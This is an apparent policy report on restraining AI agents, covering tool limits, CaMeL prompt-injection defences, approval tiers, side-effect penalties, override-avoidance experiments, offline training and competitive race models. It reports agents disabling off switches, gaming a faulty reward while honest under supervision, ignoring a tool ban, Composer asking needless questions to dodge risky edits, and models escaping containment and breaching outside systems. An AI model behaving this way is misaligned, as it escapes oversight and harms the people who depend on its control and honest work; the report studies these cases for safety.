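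A narrow set of tools can save money because the model processes a description of every available tool each time it runs. A script can also do the work of several separate tool calls. On software repairs, Codex made 17.1 calls per attempt with the single tool, compared with 22.9 with its usual set. It also wrote scripts that printed only the parts of files it needed. The longest 1% of outputs ran to at least 40,000 characters with the usual tools, compared with about 17,000 with the single tool.

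Without a convenient editing tool, Claude Code had to write a script for every change, so it produced 40% more text on repairs. Most of the extra cost came from attempts that were going badly. On repairs it usually completed with every set of tools, having only one tool raised the cost by just 4.1%. Removing tools didn't necessarily save money, since Codex's repairs cost the most when it had the shell but no editing tools.

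This experiment gave the agents fewer tools without limiting what they could do. The single tool could run any code, and Yang and colleagues had switched off the agents' permission prompts and the sandboxes that normally contain them. Withholding the billing agent's key to the live system would limit what it could do while leaving its tools mostly unchanged, and we can't infer from these results how much less useful that would make it. A single tool might even make an agent harder to supervise, because somebody has to read a program for each request instead of a labelled action such as "edit this file".

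Forbidding an agent to use a tool does not make it impossible for the agent to use it. Codex has no switch for turning off its editing tool, so the researchers told it in the prompt not to use the tool. In the repair attempts they checked, Codex edited files with the tool 344 times when it had its usual set. When told not to, it still used the tool 7 times with the shell-based set and 4 times with the single tool. So few exceptions were acceptable for a comparison of costs, but even one would be too many if the forbidden action were deleting a customer database.

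Limiting an agent to a few tools also seems to hurt its performance less now that models have improved. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which specialised tools raised an agent's success rate by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell. More recently, an agent with only a shell and about 100 lines of harness code solved more than 74% of a standard set of software repair tasks.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

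Two abilities can be more dangerous together than either is alone. If the billing agent reads customers' emails and can also issue refunds, somebody could email it instructions to pay them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The company could prevent it by removing either ability, but then the agent couldn't handle complaints.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the agent's abilities to read emails and use tools, but separates them. One language model sees the user's request but not the emails, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to use and when. Another model extracts information from the emails but has no tools. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check rules before every tool call. One such rule might allow private data to be sent only to people who are permitted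 to read it.

The restriction makes the agent less flexible, because the program has to provide for everything that might happen. The contents of an email can determine which of the program's branches the agent follows, but can't add a new branch. The agent can refund everyone who was charged twice by checking each complaint against the accounts, but it can't do whatever a customer's email requests unless its program already covers that kind of request.

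In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams in which one agent gives tasks to others. Across five language models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had it. The remaining weakness was in the messages between agents, because an instruction from a trusted agent could contain untrusted data. The researchers therefore built an extended version that sends instructions and data separately, and no attack on it succeeded.

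The extended version made the agents less useful, but the loss tended to shrink as the models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones, perhaps because better models write programs that anticipate more of what can happen. Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't test any rules about where data may go, because the results would have depended on which rules they picked. A company that added strict ones might lose more usefulness.

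CaMeL protects an agent against other people's instructions but not against bad behavior the agent learned in training. If reinforcement learning has taught the planning model to weaken tests, the model can write a program that weakens them, and the rest of the system will run that program unless a rule forbids it.

### Choosing which actions need approval

A person could approve each action before the agent takes it, but this is slow, and Branwen's argument about human speed limits applies in full. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that developers sort actions into three tiers before they build the agent. They use a hospital system that prepares patients for discharge and a program that reviews changes to code as examples:

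| Tier | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | Reads charts and compares lists of medicines | Reads the changes and runs automatic checks |
| The agent proposes and a person approves | Drafts discharge instructions for a clinician | Drafts comments for the developer |
| The agent never acts | Signing discharge orders or changing standing medication orders | Merging changes or altering protected parts of the code |

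The hospital system must also hand control back to staff under certain conditions, such as when information has been missing from a chart for two hours. Arora and colleagues point out that someone should deliberately decide whether an agent keeps trying, because an agent without a stopping rule may continue long after it should have asked for help.

Under the proposal, developers would also have to justify using an agent at all. The hospital work justifies one because its steps are unpredictable and involve several computer systems. The code reviewer does not, because its steps are mostly known in advance and a language model that only responds to a prompt would be enough. In such cases, giving up autonomy sacrifices very little usefulness. The proposal draws on advice from two experienced practitioners, but the researchers have not yet tested it on working systems.

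The tiers can save a lot of time. Suppose a billing job involves 200 actions, of which 150 only read something, 45 edit a copy of the code, and 5 change the live system. Approving every action at 20 seconds each would take an engineer 67 minutes. If the engineer reviewed only the five changes to the live system and spent two minutes on each, the work would take 10 minutes and the review of those changes would be more careful. This works only if the tiers are right, because the 45 edits to the copy could cause harm if someone installed the copy on the live system without reading it.

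Another approach is to require a person to intervene after an agent has taken a fixed number of steps. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer. But the limit applies regardless of what the steps do. If each tool call counts as a step, a ten-step limit would stop Codex twice during a typical repair in Yang and colleagues' tests, perhaps when it had only read harmless files. Codex could also do something irreversible before it reached the limit and a person intervened.

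Approval provides little protection if people stop paying attention. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who accepts every request is right 99.9% of the time, so a company can't tell from a high acceptance rate whether its reviewers are careful. It could find out by occasionally adding a fake request that they should refuse. If reviewers refuse only 30% of the fakes, and real harmful requests are equally easy to spot, approval prevents less than a third of the harm while interrupting every job. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work that found human oversight of autonomous systems was often superficial, included in the design but absent in practice.

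### Charging for side effects

Nobody can list every harmful action in advance. Some researchers have therefore tried a general charge for side effects, so that training maximises

reward − λ · side effects

where λ sets the price of doing damage. This resembles the KL penalty, except that the agent pays for changing its surroundings instead of for departing from a base policy. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes an early experiment with different values of λ in SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds filled with patterns of living cells. An agent has to complete a task without disturbing patterns that have nothing to do with it. Its overall score is

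75 · reward + 25 · (1 − steps/1,000) − 200 · side effects

An agent that earned half the available reward in 500 steps, with side effects of 0.3, would score 37.5 + 12.5 − 60 = −10, which is lower than the zero it would score by standing still for the whole episode.

When the task was to create patterns, every agent had a negative score. Some earned a moderately high reward and others did little damage, but no value of λ produced an agent that did both. Removing patterns was easier, and all values of λ below about 0.35 gave similar results. Above that, the agents quickly stopped doing the task, and side effects fell to near zero only once they had stopped.

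A calculation shows how such a sudden change can happen. Suppose each removal earns 1 point and causes 2 units of damage, with a penalty of λ points per unit. The agent gains 1 − 2λ from each removal, so it makes every removal it can when λ is below 0.5 and none when λ is above 0.5. The change can be gradual only if some removals cause less damage than others and the agent can tell which ones.

In a third SafeLife task, agents had to reach an exit by crossing either fragile green patterns or sturdy yellow ones that soon recovered. Higher penalties reduced the damage but left a good deal of it, and the agents did not reliably learn to take the yellow route at any penalty setting. The penalty lowered the agents' reward when they caused damage, but evidently did not help them recognise which patterns were fragile.

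These agents learned everything about their world from playing. A language model has already learned a lot about what people value, so it might respond to a penalty much more sensibly. But side effects are harder to measure outside a game. A program can count disturbed cells, but someone has to judge whether a billing agent that rewrote twelve files damaged the code or repaired it.

### Does an agent learn to avoid being overridden?

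A supervisor or filter may also replace an agent's action with a safer one while the agent is still training. The agent could learn to avoid these overrides, for example by disabling its off switch, or it could learn as though they never happened. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove that the outcome depends on the training algorithm.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

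reward + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

where s′ is the next state. The maximum assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action, even if the supervisor always blocks it. And when the supervisor replaces one action with another, the algorithm updates its estimate for the action that actually happened, so the blocked action keeps its high value. A Q-learning agent therefore has no incentive to avoid being overridden.

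Sarsa learns from the value of one particular next action, whereas Q-learning uses the highest value among the possible next actions. If that particular action is the one the agent intended, overrides don't affect what Sarsa learns, as with Q-learning. If it is the action that was carried out, the agent learns that some situations lead to overrides and tries to avoid those situations. Evolution strategies treat the whole policy as a black box, trying many variations and favouring those with the highest total reward, so they will find any way of avoiding overrides that increases that reward.

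Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms in three small simulated environments. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random. In the third, the agent chooses whether to do a task with a faulty reward in reality or in a simulation, but ends up in the other one 10% of the time. Doing the task as intended earns 2 points in reality and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the fault earns one more point in either. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the fault there, the supervisor stops it and it loses 3 points.

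| Algorithm | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Average points in the supervised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, using the intended action | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, using the action carried out | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | 2.7 |

The last column follows from the behaviour each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs. For example, Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the fault everywhere, which gives 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. The evolution strategy learned to work honestly in the simulation and exploit the fault in reality. An agent that was always honest would have averaged 1.8 points.

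The agents that ignored overrides were the least useful by this measure. They kept trying actions that the supervisor stopped, and they didn't learn to avoid the whisky, which was dangerous to them. Langlois and Everitt still consider them arguably the best agents in the supervised task, because they made the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. The developer could then correct the reward, whereas the evolution strategy's high score would have hidden the problem.

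Today's coding agents probably don't ignore restrictions in this way. When a system refuses a tool call, the agent usually sees an error message, and its training record includes the call it attempted. Langlois and Everitt explain that if an algorithm observes the attempted action, the override becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning will account for it. Composer 2's training rewards every action in a successful attempt, so it could reinforce whatever the agent did to get round a refusal. This is a reason for concern, but the proofs can't predict how coding agents will behave because they cover much simpler systems that store their estimates in a table.

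The developer could discard every attempt that includes a refused call, but that might create a new incentive. When Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, Composer learned to make such calls on hard tasks.

### Freezing what the agent has learned

An agent with frozen weights can't be trained to evade restrictions that the developer adds at release. Freezing therefore helps keep the other limits effective and the developer's test results valid. But the developer gives up gains like those Cursor measured when it trained Composer on customers' reactions, which could add up over many rounds of training.

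Regulators of medical software have found a compromise between freezing a system and letting it change freely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI systems before hospitals can use them, and a significant change can require another review. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency explained how a manufacturer can get a "predetermined change control plan" approved along with the original product. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan may need one.

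For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one. The company with the billing agent could retrain it every month on approved records and test each version before release. Arora and colleagues recommend testing more than accuracy. In their hospital example, developers must recheck after every upgrade of the underlying model that the system respects the boundaries between tiers and calls for help when it should, and a clinician must approve the change.

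These checks would slow improvement considerably. Cursor has released new versions of Composer as often as every five hours. If testing and approval took a week, it could have released up to 33 versions in that time. The FDA's approach is also better suited to systems whose improvements are easy to describe beforehand. A stroke detector has one task and a clear measure of error, but an agent that maintains software may change in ways that its developer hasn't thought to test. Composer, for example, began asking needless questions to avoid risky edits, and a test of the quality of its finished code might not have revealed this.

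An agent's notes need their own rules because they can change its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. Arora and colleagues distinguish memory that lasts for one job from memory that persists. Their hospital system deletes a patient's details when the case closes and keeps only anonymous patterns, with permission. This protects privacy and limits how far the system can drift, but the system can't recall a returning patient.

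### Training without the live internet

In autumn 2026, two leading developers cut off their models' internet access during some of their research. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had done things it should not have on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. For example, it submitted a sensitive form. The company judged that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), it also stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations.

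Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let its frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security.

OpenAI had described some of the cost in August, when it was already isolating its research systems but had not yet announced the full cut-off. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It had put untrusted programs in stronger sandboxes, separated risky work from the internet, and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. Many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra models were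 still waiting to move to the new systems. The statement covers all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from losing internet access.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varied a lot between jobs. This expense continues for as long as the models run, whereas much of the cost of building an isolated system comes at the start. A developer that relied on monitoring alone to avoid the cost of isolation would therefore still spend a good deal.

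Working offline could also make agents less useful. A copied website doesn't change, go down or run out of stock, so an agent that has practised only on copies may be less prepared for real websites. How much less depends on how realistic the copies are. But an agent without the internet can't look up published answers, which was a common form of cheating in Dreadnode's audit. Offline tests may therefore produce lower scores that better reflect what the agent can do, and offline training is less likely to reward it for finding someone else's solution.

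Cutting an agent off from the internet works only if engineers set up the isolation correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three earlier incidents of unauthorised access to an outside company's misconfigured test environment, which let Claude models reach the internet. OpenAI now has its strongest models search its isolated systems for weaknesses, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

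The same document distinguishes these research systems from the ones in which customers use released models. Models in development need more isolation because they may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar progression, from sandboxes during research, to close monitoring when staff use a model, to protections against misuse once customers have it. Customers can therefore still have agents that browse the web, and the immediate effect of the cut-off is to slow the developer's research.

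## Whether restraint can survive competition

Isolating its research systems delayed OpenAI's work, and a delay hurts a company more when its rivals keep working. A developer may think limits on its agents are worthwhile and still drop them because a competitor might drop its own.

### Two companies and a liability rule

Suppose two companies sell competing agents, and each decides whether to limit its own. The table gives one company's yearly earnings in millions of dollars. The same figures apply to the other company.

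| | Rival limits its agent | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company limits its agent | 45 | 10 |
| Company doesn't | 55 | 20 |

If the rival limits its agent, the company can raise its earnings from 45 to 55 by dropping its own limits, because customers will switch to the more capable product. If the rival doesn't limit its agent, the company can raise its earnings from 10 to 20 by dropping its own limits. The company does better without limits whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both drop their limits and earn 20 each when they could have earned 45. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise doesn't solve it, since each company gains 10 by breaking it.

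Suppose that a company with an unrestricted agent has to pay for the harm the agent causes, at an average of L a year. The company then earns 55 − L if its rival keeps its limits and 20 − L if its rival drops them. Once L exceeds 10, keeping the limits earns more in both cases. At L = 12, for example, dropping them would bring 43 instead of 45, or 8 instead of 10. Both companies then keep their limits and earn 45, and neither pays anything. At L = 8, both would still drop their limits, and each would earn 12.

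### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can give up some safety without giving up all of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

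The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s · e to it. But if it wins anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e · n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster at μ = 2:

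| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Information can also add danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Extra teams can sometimes make the race slightly safer. When each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 4, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

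For limits on agents, the most important quantity is μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If a limit hardly reduces an agent's usefulness, μ is high, and competitors are more likely to keep the limit because they gain little by dropping it. When two teams know only their own capabilities and have an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% at μ = 1 to 33% at μ = 2 and 8% at μ = 4.

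Armstrong and colleagues' model fits a race to a single decisive invention better than it fits the market for coding agents, where several companies sell at once and customers can switch from month to month. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, so no team can respond to what its rivals do.

### The safety tax

Researchers call the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one the "safety tax". Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how competing developers respond to it when the price of computing changes. Each developer divides its computing between performance, p, and safety, s:

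p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing spent on performance and safety, and A, B, α and β describe how productive that spending is. The odds of avoiding a disaster are s, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning the market equals its share of the developers' total performance.

The size of the tax depends on θ. If θ is high, every gain in performance makes safety harder to achieve. If θ is zero or negative, as may happen when only safe products sell, there is little or no tax. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

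If a developer doubles its spending on both, the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19% at θ = 0.5 but fall by 29% at θ = 2. So when the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the outcome safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if θ is above it.

A government could also subsidise one developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes the developer wants only to win, since one that valued advanced AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance.

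Small subsidies can reduce safety. Subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often does so, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. Subsidies improve safety more reliably when they go to a developer that believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival believes, but only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. These results should make us cautious about the common argument that a slightly more careful company improves safety by staying at the frontier, although the model covers subsidies, not a company's decision to compete. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values, so they describe their results as robust observations, not proofs.

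### Carlsmith on which restraint is feasible

In all of these models, a developer has a reason to cut corners when its rivals hold back. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that this reason may disappear when the danger is great enough. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which would be subject to much of the restraint he discusses, but he is not writing on the company's behalf.

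In Carlsmith's example, human extinction has a probability of 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose your government values a surviving world at 100 if your country leads it, 40 if the rival does, and 70 if they share power. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, so your government should hold back too. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4 × 40 = 16, and your government should probably rush as well. This is a "stag hunt", a game in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. A government that assumes its rival will rush can therefore bring about the race that everyone feared. Carlsmith accepts that this reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush regardless.

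He separates restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that depends on other developers. A developer with a lead can "burn" it by slowing down until its rivals have nearly caught up, but this gains no more time than the length of its lead. A developer can also drop out of the race and publish safety research, though the companies that remain will be as dangerous as before.

He is more hopeful about national regulation than about other collective measures, though he is fairly pessimistic even about that. Companies could still compete and keep secrets from each other, but each would have to convince a neutral regulator that its next system was safe, much as aircraft makers do.

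Carlsmith thinks controls on computing could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, even between hostile states. Advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers, and large data centres are hard to hide. Research into better algorithms is much easier to conceal. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing would catch up with a paused leader in about 27 months, and one with a hundredth in about 53. Progress might slow during a pause, or AI researchers might speed it up. He therefore doubts a pause could last for decades.

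Deciding when to resume is also difficult, because an international inspector who judges whether a new American system is safe would have to see how it works. If some inspectors might be working for China, the American government would expect its secrets to leak, perhaps directly to a hidden Chinese project.

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might abuse its power, especially if it also controlled the only advanced project. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states. Even if all goes well, people will die during a delay from causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent. He puts each person's risk of such a death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends civilisation's prospects at about 0.1% a year. To be worthwhile, another year of delay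 would therefore have to reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

He also considers restricting the kind of AI that is built instead of the pace of development. Narrower, less agentic or more short-sighted systems might provide many of the same benefits, but he expects them to lose more usefulness than Aguirre hopes. If he is right, those systems would face the heaviest competitive pressure.

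### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's safety policy of 2023 implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests had often failed to establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they were weak evidence that others should act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to build.

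Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts most weight on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the two-company game, Anthropic fears earning 10 while its rival earns 55. But it changed the policy before facing this situation, which the policy acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

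The remaining promises are conditional and cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic promises to delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. This is a reasonable strategy in a stag hunt, but it depends on good information about rivals, and in a close race the first condition may never apply. The promises now concern the near future. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models.

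In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Admitting high risk in a report and justifying release anyway will probably draw less public scrutiny than breaking an explicit promise to pause would have. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments. They argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

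Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. A footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep, and they note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard. Zvi, however, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude such commitments are worthless.

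The episode is good evidence that competition can lead a company to weaken a promise of future restraint when keeping it would require sacrifices. It is weaker evidence about the limits examined in earlier sections, because Anthropic never promised to make its agents optimise less hard or plan less far ahead.

### Cheap models that anyone can modify

Developers who publish their models' weights add to the competitive pressure, because anyone can run and change those models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The report found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The companies named include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

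Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains why a developer's precautions may not survive the release of a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. They should also be able to undo the effects of short-horizon training or a strong KL penalty by retraining the agent on a reward of their choice. Restrictions on tools are even easier to remove because they are part of the code around the model, which the new owner writes.

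A law that bound only the largest developers would therefore leave customers with an alternative. This matters less if the open models are many months behind, because a company with a limited but more advanced agent may still have the better product.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, though no formal agreement or law required it to. When it announced the pause, it said it was also still holding back its largest planned training run while it looked for better evidence that such models would behave as intended. One of its agents had already escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

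Another stop came in September, after a research model found a gap in the system that filtered internet address lookups and escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

Not all competitors stopped as well. After the August announcement, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or restricting some releases, but that "neither is stopping". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra computing, which means the company is absorbing part of the cost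 of caution.

The two pauses show that a leading developer can pause alone for a short time. They probably set back progress only slightly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a developer that made no progress for two weeks would end up with a horizon about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have had. But both pauses followed embarrassing failures and served to repair containment, so they don't show that a company would accept a permanently weaker product.

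Employees may make it easier for companies to show restraint. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it, and calling for the ability to pace it. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Endorsing it is easy for a company, but staff can quote the endorsement when their employer speeds up.

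### Customers who want less autonomy

Many businesses currently don't prefer unrestricted agents, although the two-company game assumes that customers do. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a study of 500 large companies by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% reported that their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and only 16% thought their security could readily handle threats specific to agents.

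Businesses limit what agents can do, which systems they can reach, and when a person must step in. A manager at the security company TrendAI said that several specialised agents are easier to contain than one agent with full access. The head of the software company QBurst argued that most businesses should use cheaper, less capable models for now.

This demand can change the companies' incentives. Suppose customers' distrust reduces the earnings of an unrestricted agent by 30%. A company that drops its limits alone then earns 38.5 instead of 55, which is less than the 45 it would earn by keeping them. But if both companies drop their limits, each earns 14, which is still more than the 10 it would earn by restricting its agent alone. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which each company does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. Keeping limits would be the better choice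 whatever the rival did only if distrust reduced earnings by more than half.

But customers' caution may not last. The study describes containment as the current limit on what agents may do, so better security could lead the same businesses to allow more. Customers also care mainly about damage to themselves. A bank has a strong reason to stop its agent from emptying accounts, but much less reason to pay for protection against a small increase in the risk of a global disaster. And customers mostly ask for limits on access and autonomy. A buyer can see that an agent has no key to the payment system, but would notice a strong KL penalty in training only as a lower score.

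### Liability, insurance and national law

Liability works best for harm that is common enough to predict and small enough to pay for. An agent that charges customers twice will produce a steady flow of claims, which its developer can compare with the cost of a limit. Liability works less well for rare disasters, because the damages can exceed what the company has. If an unrestricted agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster each year, damages would have to be $10 billion for average liability to reach the $10 million a year that the game requires. A company with $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its average liability is at most $1 million a year. Victims would also have to prove which agent caused the harm.

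Compulsory insurance could make more money available for compensation and give insurers a reason to inspect the agent. Suppose a policy covers $500 million of damage, and the yearly chance of a full claim is 1% for an unrestricted agent and 0.2% for a limited one. The expected yearly claims are $5 million and $1 million, so an insurer could offer a discount of about $4 million for limits it could verify. The discount wouldn't outweigh a $10 million gain from dropping the limits, but it would help alongside liability or customer demand. No insurer could cover the loss of control that Cohen and colleagues fear, especially if it caused human extinction.

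A regulator can act before any harm occurs. So far, most of the relevant law concerns disclosure. Anthropic points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act, which have started to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could comply and still deploy an agent that optimises as hard as its rivals' agents. But disclosure can help customers, insurers and courts judge whether the developer took reasonable care.

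A ban like the one Cohen and colleagues propose would bind every company in a country, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by complying, but companies could still fall behind competitors abroad. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence so that they don't compete by lowering them.

### What the Manchester Compact and the US-China talks commit anyone to

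On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office set this out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact is still a proposal that binds no country, and Britain has committed only to pursue it. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham also indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. British developers may therefore wait some time for binding rules.

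The United States and China have agreed on somewhat more, though little of it is in writing. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said the two sides agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

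None of this limits how hard an agent may optimise, how far ahead it may plan or which tools it may use. "Human control" could mean that an engineer carefully reviews and approves each action, or that someone clicks "accept" a thousand times a day. The incident channel may still be useful, because governments that learn about each other's accidents have more reason to believe they share a danger, and cooperation in a stag hunt depends on that belief.

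### How long a verified pause could last

A binding agreement would also need a way to detect violations. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian legislators that the world can't yet verify and enforce an agreement to stop advancing frontier AI, and should build the ability to do so in case it is needed.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long such an agreement might last. In his main example, one country is six months behind another, and both stop improving their systems but continue safety research. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, and the leader can use that time to detect the breach and respond. But both countries keep acquiring computers during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after 24 months would need only 5.74 months to reach that level.

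A shorter warning requires closer, more expensive monitoring. Gan finds that after 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating then costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent cooperation from the start. If the follower had as much computing as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

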